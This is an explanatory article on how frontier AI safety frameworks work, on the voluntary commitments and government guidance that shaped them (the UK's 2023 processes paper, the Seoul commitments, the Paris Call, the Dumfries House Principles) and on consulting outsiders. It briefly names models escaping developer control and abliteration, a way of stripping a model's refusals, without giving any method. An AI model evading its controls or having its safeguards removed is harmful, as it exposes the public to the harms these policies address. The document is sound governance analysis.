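# How shared guidance shapes the safety policies that AI companies publish

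## Company safety policies and the guidance written for them

An AI safety policy is a document in which a company tells the public how it manages the risks of its AI models. The most relevant policies here come from developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their day. These policies address severe harms such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and systems that escape their developer's control. Governments, research institutes and civil society groups have written guidance for these companies on what a safety policy could or should contain. Drafters usually divide guidance into practices, which are single items that a company can adopt or leave out, such as letting outside evaluators test a model before release. Many drafters also hold a consultation, in which they seek outside groups' views and use them in the text.

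Several leading developers have adopted the same type of safety policy, called a safety framework. The company sets levels of dangerous ability in advance, known as capability thresholds, and commits to particular steps when a model reaches each one. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover matters such as unlawful discrimination at scale.

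### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's policy on biological weapons is a fairly clear example. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, includes the relevant passages from version 2 of OpenAI's framework in its 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The threat is that someone without specialist training uses a model to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI sets a "High" capability threshold at the point where a model can give such a person "meaningful counterfactual assistance". To judge whether the help is counterfactual, OpenAI compares it with what the same person could have done with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not reach the threshold.

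Developers then test the model indirectly, because measuring weapon-making itself would be unethical. In one method, biology experts write long-form questions, and testers compare the model's accuracy with that of experts. Another method is the uplift trial, which measures how much access to the model helps a novice. Anthropic ran such trials on its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. OpenAI concluded from its assessments that its deep research model, before the company added safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

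If a model crosses the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before release and security controls during development. These controls mainly protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risk. A second threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that could, if connected to the right tools and equipment, carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misuse during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

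Much depends on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently", because it chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Its framework is more informative than a general promise to be careful, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI on several of the steps.

### Why outsiders want policies they can read and compare

Developers know far more about their models than governments or users do. They see test results first, know what safeguards they have tried, and employ many of the people who can interpret this information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the resulting difficulty for lawmakers as an evidence dilemma: rules written too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed to serious harm. Requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk is one way to get more evidence before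 deciding what the rules should be.

AI is also an unusual product because a new model may unexpectedly gain dangerous abilities. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic compared AI to an imaginary car industry in which each new model had some chance of spontaneously gaining a dangerous power, like the ability to fire a rocket boost. Last year's inspection would be of limited use in that industry. A regulator would want to know how the manufacturer looks for new powers and what it does when it finds one, which is roughly what a safety framework covers.

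A published safety policy is evidence of what a company intends, but it doesn't show whether the company follows through. In 2023 Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK government's Frontier AI Taskforce, called greater transparency about safety policies "a first step towards providing assurance" that companies develop their systems responsibly, and that modest description seems right. Three years later, British officials still had few means of checking what companies did. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in the UK's approach.

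Published policies can still be hard to compare. Microsoft also has a level called "High" for biological and similar weapons, but it covers meaningful help to a moderately skilled person with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one. Significantly lowering the barriers for a low-skilled person counts as "Critical". Two companies could therefore both report a model at "High" and mean rather different things. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) notes large differences across the industry in how developers define thresholds and test for them. Governments and institutes publish some guidance as companion documents to company policies, to help readers interpret and compare them.

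### From the White House to Seoul

The White House announced the first set of joint promises on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). These were public promises that no law required the companies to make. The companies agreed to new security testing, to treating model weights as core intellectual property and to a process for watermarking AI-generated audio and images, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). They also agreed to publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary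 Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies' commitments about particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of the time, which excluded everything already on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

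A more serious weakness was the link between testing and release. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, pointed out that the companies had not explained how the results of red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) would affect decisions to deploy. For instance, it was not clear that senior staff had to see the results before approving a release. Arguably, a company could have found something alarming in testing and released the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

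Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both if it became able to build more capable models before it could follow the safety procedures for the relevant level. It described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy and credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. METR says that it introduced the concept, which is compatible with Anthropic's account because METR began as that centre's evaluations team. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened its unilateral commitments in version 3.0, released in February 2026.

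In the same month as Anthropic's first policy, the UK's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to outline their safety policies ahead of the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The request covered nine areas, from capability thresholds to audits of training data. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists these areas and links to the replies, which came out on 27 October. The government's press release listed six companies (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), but its page of replies also includes one from Inflection.

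Officials published their own guidance on the same day, under the same main title. In the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, they wrote that the processes were not "government policy that must be enacted". They meant the paper as a reference for companies developing their policies and "as a companion for readers of these policies". They also acknowledged that nobody had yet established best practices for safety in frontier AI development.

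One of the practices in the paper was responsible capability scaling, the government's name for setting risk thresholds in advance and tying safeguards or a pause to each. Anthropic had announced a similar approach about five weeks earlier, and officials acknowledged that several companies were already putting the idea into practice. In its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the endorsement and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. The government was recommending to other companies a practice that some already followed, so it is difficult to credit the guidance with every later policy that resembles it.

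The recommendation became a promise on 21 May 2024, when the UK and South Korean governments announced at a second summit, in Seoul, that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories from outside the United States included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from Abu Dhabi and Zhipu from China. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the companies also agreed to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. According to METR (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies of this kind at that point, so the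 other thirteen companies had to write new ones.

MLex (2025) reported on 7 February 2025 that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI had since signed, bringing the total to twenty.

Frameworks followed quickly, but their number then levelled off. The number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). METR also counted twelve that December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhu's study of September 2026 still covers twelve developers. All twelve signed the Seoul commitments, either at the summit or later, so eight of the twenty signatories are not among them. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes no published framework for six of these eight: 01.AI, Inflection,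 MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Companies have kept revising their policies. Zhu counted nine published versions of Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

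### Guidance, commitments, codes and statutes

Documents with very different legal force are easy to confuse because they often contain similar sentences about thresholds and testing. A company writes its own safety policy, but four other kinds of document affect what goes into it.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | A government, institute or other body | None in law; a company may use it or ignore it | The UK paper of October 2023 |
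| Voluntary commitment | Governments, nonprofits or companies, with companies agreeing to the text | A public promise with no legal duty to make it | The Seoul commitments of 2024 |
| Code of practice | In the EU, independent experts in a process run by the AI Office | A company may choose to follow it as a way of showing that it meets legal duties | The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
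| Statute | A legislature | Binding on the companies it covers | California's Senate Bill 53 |

Even guidance from a powerful institution can be non-binding. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, called for new technical practices but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It expressed hope in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that the resulting best practice could later inform formal standards. Guidance may also help create a norm, a practice that people expect companies in an industry to follow whether or not a law requires it.

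With a voluntary commitment, the company's agreement matters more than who drafted it. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between the UK and the United States, drafted the Dumfries House Principles after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the signatories in December 2026. If the foundation had published its ten principles for responsible AI development without any signatures, they would have been guidance.

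Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a developer that declines must still show by some other route that it meets its duties under the AI Act. California requires large frontier developers by law to write, publish and comply with a framework, and New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, as set out in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California law does not set the thresholds used in these frameworks, so each developer largely chooses its own and must describe how it defines and assesses them.

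## Drafting guidance: what to include and how firmly to say it

Anyone drafting guidance on safety policies has to decide which practices to include and how strongly to recommend each one. The UK government's October 2023 paper is a useful example because its drafters had little to copy. They called it the world's first overview of emerging safety processes for frontier AI. The paper has two purposes that call for different approaches. It is a reference for developers, who want advice on what to do, and a companion for readers, who mostly want a neutral account of what a policy might contain. It switches between advice and neutral description throughout.

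### Nine processes and where they came from

The drafters sorted their practices into nine groups, which they called processes.

| Process | What it covers | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Setting risk thresholds in advance and tying safeguards, or a pause, to each | An emerging framework that some companies already used |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | Testing for dangerous abilities, loss of control, societal harms and weak security | The July 2023 commitments |
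| Model reporting and information sharing | Telling governments, other developers, users and the public about models and incidents | The July 2023 commitments |
| Security controls, including securing model weights | Protecting models and the systems around them from attackers and insiders | The July 2023 commitments |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Giving outsiders a way to report flaws they find after release | The July 2023 commitments |
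| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Watermarks, databases of AI output and similar tools | The July 2023 commitments |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Studying risks, sharing findings and working with outside researchers | The July 2023 commitments |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Spotting and limiting harmful use, and preparing for the worst cases | Added by the UK government |
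| Data input controls and audits | Finding and removing training data likely to give a model dangerous abilities | Added by the UK government |

Building on the July 2023 commitments made sense because leading companies had already made public promises on those six subjects. The companies had little reason to object to the list, and officials could concentrate on detail. On external testing, for example, officials added advice that developers give evaluators enough time, access to versions of the model without its safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Testing without safeguards matters because users may find a way round them. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can fine-tune the model, so evaluators who cannot do the same will miss some of the danger. Officials also wanted evaluators to be free to discuss their results, except on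 matters such as trade secrets and information that could help someone cause serious harm.

They put no numbers on any of this. "Sufficient time" could mean two days or two months.

Officials added two processes, data controls and misuse monitoring. Data controls apply before training, when a developer can still remove harmful material, while misuse monitoring applies mainly after release, when people outside the company start using the model for their own purposes.

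Each process has a short summary, a list of practices, some background, and the same practices again with detailed advice. A busy reader could stop at the list, but the list is much less demanding than the advice below it.

### Responsible capability scaling, step by step

The first process has seven practices. Imagine a developer planning a model more capable than any it has trained before.

1. The developer assesses the risks before training begins, and again before release. It can't leave this until release, because someone could steal or leak a model that the company never meant to publish. The assessment covers unlikely but severe harms, and takes account of benefits too. A big change later, such as giving the model new tools, could prompt a fresh assessment.
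2. It sets risk thresholds in advance.
3. It commits to specific mitigations (measures that reduce risk) at each threshold, and to going ahead only if they are in place. It then assesses the risk that remains. One possible rule is to accept this risk only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable". The developer tells the government when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment.
4. It matches the mitigations to the stage. The drafters distinguish further training, small-scale internal use, large-scale release, added powers such as internet access, and irreversible steps such as publishing the weights. They advise trying small or reversible deployments first.
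5. It prepares to pause. This could include warning customers that they may lose access, and making contingency plans to limit the disruption.
6. It shares details of its risk assessments and mitigations with governments and other AI companies, including which teams take part.
7. It makes particular people accountable inside the company, for example through approval by the board and named individuals for key decisions. It also lets outsiders verify that it follows its own policy.

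The fifth practice is weaker than it looks because officials ask the developer only to *prepare* to pause. The commitment to stop comes from the third practice, under which the developer proceeds only if its mitigations are in place. A company that adopted the fifth practice without the third would have a plan for stopping but no commitment to use it.

### From a summary line to a testable threshold

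The second practice, which the summary describes in one line, is for developers to specify thresholds that limit the risk they will accept, such as a level of risk from cyberattacks or fraud that a model release should not create. A company could satisfy this by writing that it will never release a model with an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Readers would learn almost nothing from that, since no company plans to do the opposite.

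The detailed advice is much more demanding. The developer first defines the outcomes that would breach the threshold and links them to dangerous abilities a model could have, then turns this definition into specific, testable observations. Officials also gave a standard for success, which is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether the model has met the threshold.

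The drafters' example of an objective, to avoid deploying a system that "significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud", would need more work to meet this standard. Two experts could study the same test results and disagree about whether the risk had increased "significantly". Suppose the developer instead builds ten practice networks and sets the threshold at three break-ins by the model without human help (both numbers are illustrative). Two people who watched the same tests would count the same break-ins. The developer could decide beforehand what to do if the model reached the threshold, and an outsider could later ask whether it had done so.

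Observers applying OpenAI's later "High" threshold for biological weapons would all use the same 2021 baseline, but they could still disagree about how much help is "meaningful".

However, officials thought the science of evaluation was too young for any set of tests to detect every identified risk reliably. A model might fail to break into any of the ten networks and still do something alarming that nobody had thought to test for. They therefore suggested that developers also consider wider evidence, including unexpected behaviour, expert forecasts and information from other companies.

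Considering wider evidence alongside the test result is sensible, but it brings back the personal judgement that testable thresholds were supposed to reduce. Observers who agree on the number of break-ins may not agree on what a strange incident means. One solution would be to let the wider evidence add to concern about a model but never override a bad test result. Three break-ins would always trigger the mitigations, while a lower score would not by itself show that the model was safe. The drafters did not adopt this rule, so a company could cite the wider evidence to discount a bad test result.

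Developers test at intervals, so a model can pass a threshold between tests. Officials therefore suggested deliberately cautious thresholds, with lower "buffer" thresholds that trigger action early. In the example, if the number of break-ins has never risen by more than one between tests, the developer could start adding safeguards at two.

Risk thresholds of this kind differ slightly from the capability thresholds in later safety frameworks. The drafters wanted developers to define them by the risk that remains with existing mitigations in place. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold if one had better safeguards.

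Officials wrote only that companies "may" publish their thresholds. This seems too weak given the standard they had just set, because observers cannot agree on whether a model has met a threshold they haven't seen.

### How firm the wording is

Officials wrote most of the detailed advice as instructions ("Give external evaluators sufficient time") but softened the particulars with "could" and "may". They were firmer on security, writing that developers "must maintain an awareness of possible attacks" and should release only models that have been through security evaluations. This is probably because British security agencies had already published security guidance, which gave the drafters what they called "a strong foundation". By contrast, the drafters admitted that nobody knew how reliable the current methods of model evaluation were.

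Officials offered all the practices as a "potential menu" and said they were not suggesting or mandating any particular combination. This was probably the right choice in 2023, because nobody had good evidence about which practices worked, companies released their models in different ways, and a premature rule could have forced everyone to use a poor test.

When guidance offers a menu of practices, companies can adopt the easy ones and ignore the demanding ones. The practices also depend on each other more than the word "menu" implies. Officials described evaluations as "a necessary input" to a scaling policy, because a company that set thresholds but skipped the evaluations would not know when it had reached one. The drafters could have kept most of the flexibility by identifying a small core of practices that only work together and offering the rest as options.

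Officials also mixed practices that some companies already followed with proposals that academics and civil society groups were still considering. If they had recorded only existing practice, the companies would in effect have written their own standard. Including newer ideas gave developers something to aim for. However, officials rarely labelled which items were established and which were proposals. One exception is the chapter on reporting, where they noted that developers already used model cards (short public documents describing a model) and that some other practices were for future consideration. Without such labels, a reader who finds an item missing from a company's policy can't tell whether the company has fallen behind its competitors or declined to try an unproven idea.

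The processes are listed in no order of importance, so watermarking has the same standing as halting the development of a dangerous model. A company could cover most of the nine areas and still leave out the ones that matter most. But to rank them, officials would have had to take sides on which harms are worst, and their critics that autumn disagreed completely about this.

Limiting the guidance to frontier developers was easier to defend. Officials argued that risk depends mainly on a model's capabilities, and they did not want to burden smaller companies with measures meant for the most powerful models. But as the leading models improve, an older model drops out of scope, even though its capabilities haven't changed and it may still be dangerous enough to need safeguards.

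Officials admitted that some of the measures might prove "technically infeasible or undesirable", and they called the paper a snapshot that they expected to update. This candour makes it easier to revise the guidance later without embarrassment. But because the general admission does not identify the doubtful measures, it also gives a company an excuse for leaving out almost any of them. Specific admissions are more helpful. For instance, officials wrote that the market for third-party audits was "currently nascent", so a developer could see what the obstacle was and a reader could check a year later whether it had gone away.

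### Who should assess the risk?

Around the time of the Bletchley summit, two critics with nearly opposite views about AI objected to much the same thing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI smarter than humans, thought no company could scale frontier AI responsibly at that point and that progress towards such systems should stop indefinitely. He still found most of the nine requests fine. He considered reporting to governments clearly good and data controls harmless but minor, and he welcomed companies stating conditions under which they would pause. He found independent risk assessment glaringly absent. He wanted a panel of independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each developer was imposing on the world, separately from any benefits, to help decide whether it should be allowed to continue.

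In the paper, officials recommended independent evaluators, especially before deployment, and advised developers to structure these relationships to limit conflicts of interest. They also listed independent audits as one way to verify that a company follows its scaling policy. Evaluators report what a model can do and auditors report whether the company followed its procedures, but under the guidance the company still combines this information and decides whether the overall risk is acceptable. Soares was therefore right about the omission, although the paper includes more outside scrutiny than his complaint might suggest.

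Soares also asked what would happen if the leading developers stopped because they could not proceed safely, while smaller groups were close behind. Officials had suggested that companies prepare for worst-case misuse of their own models. That does little about a competitor who continues, and no document about individual companies' policies could really solve the problem. Soares accepted this and addressed the point to governments.

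In *Figuring on Biggering*, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, dismissed catastrophic dangers as "imaginary risks from magical technologies" and thought that the industry's interests had led the government to neglect surveillance, labour rights, misinformation and greenhouse gas emissions. But his argument about responsible capability scaling doesn't depend on that dismissal. He argued that companies have every incentive to put off properly assessing risk, and that the people at risk may be a small group that is easy to ignore. Early warnings about asbestos appeared at the end of the nineteenth century, and a ban took another hundred years.

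Stilgoe was also responding to a more generous assessment by Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries. She considered the proposals a good start, because people usually wait and see with new technology. But she cautioned that developers are not the best judges of the dangers of their own technology.

Officials had taken nearly the opposite position, writing that companies would be "best placed" to determine which practices applied to them. That is plausible for technical questions such as which tests suit a model, since its developer knows this better than anyone. It is much less plausible for deciding how much risk the public should bear. The officials seem to have noticed this, since they observed that thresholds often concern risks that companies impose on society. They proposed that companies consult outsiders, including governments, when setting thresholds, but companies would still be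 free to ignore the advice.

Another of Stilgoe's objections applies to the scope of the whole paper. Facebook posed different risks with billions of users than it did in a Harvard dormitory, because of how many people used it and what they used it for. Thresholds based on a model's abilities will miss that kind of change. Officials did ask developers to evaluate societal harms such as discrimination, and to repeat their evaluations after deployment, but testing a model is a poor way to learn what happens when a whole society uses it. Stilgoe is right that this limits the approach, and drafting the thresholds more carefully would not fix it.

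### Short pledges: Paris and Dumfries House

Drafters chose a much shorter form for two documents in late 2026. The Paris Call, which world leaders and chief executives signed on 9 November, is about two pages long. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta.

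The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to share information about incidents, and they affirmed the responsibility of everyone involved in AI. The strength of each promise depends heavily on its verb. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. On incident reporting, the signatories "recognize the value" of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

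Outside testing gets the most cautious wording. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that changed nothing about its testing could reasonably claim to be keeping this promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported the French group CeSIA's complaint that the Call lacks teeth, and at least the wording on outside testing supports that complaint.

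Even the list of signatories takes some care to establish, because the published versions differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and describes the declaration as open to new endorsements. Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK appear only on the Dutch list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI only on the Canadian one. The text also differs slightly. The areas needing urgent results include verification in the Dutch version and in the version on the French presidency's website, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the Canadian version.

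The ten Dumfries House Principles are even shorter. King Charles III met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the principles were developed in confidential discussions over the following months, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The foundation published them on 4 December.

*Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026), an article in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman, lists the principles' headings. Some describe AI as "an essential engine of human progress" that can expand fulfilling work and improve education for the young and disadvantaged. Others set out values: AI must serve human beings and the environment, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should be safe, honest and transparent by design. Power over AI should not be unaccountable,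 and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one. The heading closest to safety frameworks is "Prudence at the frontier is common sense".

It is unclear whether any company has formally signed the principles. LaCasse described several companies as signatories, but the foundation's launch statement refers to participants who helped develop the principles, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that there is no list of signatories. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) calls them guidelines. If Faisal is right, the principles are closer to guidance than to a voluntary commitment, although the companies would find them awkward to disown because they helped write them.

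*King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the foundation wanted to offer values and limits against which companies and governments could judge their choices, not to prescribe a system of regulation. A head of state or chief executive can read such a short statement in a few minutes, and people who would argue for months about a testing protocol may still agree that humans should remain accountable. Broad wording also goes out of date more slowly than a list of current techniques.

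### What each form lets an outsider check

The differences are easiest to see where the three documents deal with similar subjects.

| Subject | UK guidance (2023) | Paris Call (2026) | Dumfries House Principles (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Give evaluators enough time, fine-tuning access and versions without safeguards | Support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design |
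| Stopping | Prepare to pause training or reduce access if a model reaches a threshold without the agreed mitigations | Build mechanisms to shut models down | Prudence at the frontier is common sense |
| Accountability | Consider board approval and named individuals for key decisions | Work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight | Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate |

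A reader can compare a company's policy with the UK guidance item by item, checking details such as whether the company names the person who makes the final decision and whether it gives outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards. Researchers later scored companies in roughly this way. The comparison covers only what the company has written, and the public can't see some of the most important practices. For example, officials wanted developers to justify a training run to the government before it began, but the public would see a general summary at most. A company that leaves an item out has not broken a commitment, because it never agreed to the list.

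An outsider can accuse signatories of the Paris Call of failing to do what they agreed to do, and the accusation is strongest when the promise has no qualifications. For example, a journalist could ask OpenAI or Microsoft whether it has a working shutdown mechanism for models in internal use, and "not yet" would be an embarrassing answer. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Anyone can check whether that repository exists, but the text sets no deadline, so the signatories can keep saying they are working on it. Outside testing is even harder to check, because each company can decide for itself what is "appropriate".

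An outsider can test almost nothing in the headings of the Dumfries House Principles. Nobody could show from a company's records that it had lacked prudence at the frontier unless people first agreed on what prudence requires. Sir John Lazar, President of the Royal Academy of Engineering, made a similar point when he welcomed the principles at their launch. He said it was up to engineers to turn them into responsible practice, which for him meant being clear about who is accountable at each stage, testing and monitoring systems as they change, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. UK officials had included versions of all three in their menu of practices three years earlier.

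## Consulting research institutes and civil society

The engineers Lazar had in mind are one of many groups that drafters can consult before they publish guidance. Research institutes test models and study how they fail, while unions, charities and rights groups hear from people whom AI systems have already harmed. These groups often know things that officials and companies don't. In Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into lobbying in Brussels, Nina George of the European Writers' Council explained that authors want AI companies to list the works they train on title by title because otherwise an author can neither file a complaint nor check whether a company has respected an opt-out. An official drafting a transparency rule might easily settle for a general summary of the training data without noticing that it was useless for this purpose.

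Consultation can also warn drafters about harms they have neglected and make the result more legitimate, since people tend to accept rules more readily if they had a fair chance to influence them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations and found similar reasons for involving outsiders. The documents recommended it as a way to rebalance power over decisions, understand the setting in which a system will operate, anticipate risks, build trust and allow public scrutiny. These documents were about building AI systems, but the same reasons mostly apply to writing guidance.

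Kallina and colleagues surveyed 130 people who work on AI, interviewed ten of them, and found that in practice companies involve outsiders mainly for commercial reasons, such as customer value and legal compliance. A company that says it consulted its stakeholders may only have asked its customers what they wanted.

### Informing, consulting and sharing decisions

Researchers often compare forms of participation by how much power they give participants. The best-known scale is Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation", which puts manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) uses a shorter scale for AI developers, with three levels from lowest to highest: consultation, which resembles ordinary user research; inclusion, where stakeholders influence the end product; and collaboration, where they also help shape its purpose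 and scope through long-term partnerships.

For guidance on safety policies, it is enough to distinguish three levels.

- **Informing:** the organiser tells people what it has decided, and perhaps answers questions.
- **Consulting:** people comment before the organiser decides, but the organiser is free to ignore them.
- **Sharing decisions:** the organiser cannot finish the text without the agreement of at least some participants, or lets them write part of it.

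Informing participants, consulting them and sharing a decision with them differ in what happens when a participant objects. At a meeting held to inform people, an objection comes too late to matter. In a consultation, it may change the text. If the participants share the decision, the organiser has to deal with the objection before proceeding.

Giving participants more power isn't always better. A government is accountable to voters in a way that a charity or a company is not, and a thousand participants could not each have a veto. But organisers can be tempted to describe informing people as consulting them, or consulting them as sharing power. Even academic projects, which have less commercial pressure, seldom share much power. Kallina and colleagues cite a review of 80 research articles about software developed with outside participants. In most projects, the participants had no influence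 over the core objectives.

### What the organiser has to decide

The organiser first has to choose whom to invite. An open call brings in people officials would never have thought of, but also hundreds of replies that somebody has to read. Inviting a short list of experts is much faster, but tends to reproduce what the organiser already believed.

The timing of consultation matters at least as much. Participants consulted before there is a draft can still question which harms the guidance should cover, but they have nothing specific to respond to. They can give more precise comments on a nearly finished text, though by then the organiser will probably accept only changes of wording. Consulting at both stages solves most of this problem if there is time.

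Participants who see a new version of the text a week before the others have an advantage, because they can comment while it is still easy to change. Private meetings with the drafters can give the same advantage. There may be good reasons to meet privately, for example if a company won't describe its security in front of competitors, but the organiser can still publish minutes that leave out the sensitive parts.

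Finally, the organiser decides whether to publish the replies and its reasons for accepting or rejecting suggestions. Some respondents will be less candid if everyone can read what they wrote. However, outsiders need the replies to see who asked for a change, and the reasons to tell whether the drafters rejected a suggestion or never considered it.

### The UK paper and the Bletchley letter

British officials wrote that they had worked with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society while developing their October 2023 paper. They do not appear to have published a list of these groups, an earlier draft, the comments they received or an account of what they changed. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public record which organisation obtained which changes.

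The guidance shows some indirect signs of influence. The idea of responsible capability scaling came from the Alignment Research Center, but officials could have taken it from Anthropic's policy without consulting any institute. Outside evaluators might have asked for the detailed advice on giving them enough time and access, and civil society groups might have asked for the advice on testing models for discrimination. These last two are guesses, because there is no published request to compare with the text.

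Three days after the paper came out, more than a hundred organisations and individuals complained about the summit at Bletchley Park in an open letter to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. According to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), the signatories included human rights organisations, union bodies, technology groups and academics.

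The signatories wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. In the full text, which the TUC published, they called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited". They also objected that a few corporations were trying to shape the rules, and that the summit focused on speculative risks rather than harms already happening. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 called the guest list "far from inclusive" in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home*.

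The government does not seem to have published a formal reply. The closest thing to an explanation came before the letter. Verdict's *Workers most affected by AI will be marginalised by UK summit* reported that Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, had announced earlier in October that there would be only 100 attendees because the venue was small. This is a good reason for a short guest list, but it doesn't explain who was on it. A small venue also doesn't prevent consultation on a written document, since any number of people can send in comments.

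The letter shows that many groups with a strong interest in AI felt excluded from the government's work on it that month. It doesn't prove that officials ignored civil society when drafting the guidance, because the signatories were criticising the summit. Officials didn't name the groups they worked with on the guidance, so readers can't check whether any of the signatories were among them.

### How the EU drafted its code

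The European Union left a much fuller record of how its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came about. The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The chairs and vice-chairs noted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) that the office chose them for their expertise and independence, including an absence of financial interests.

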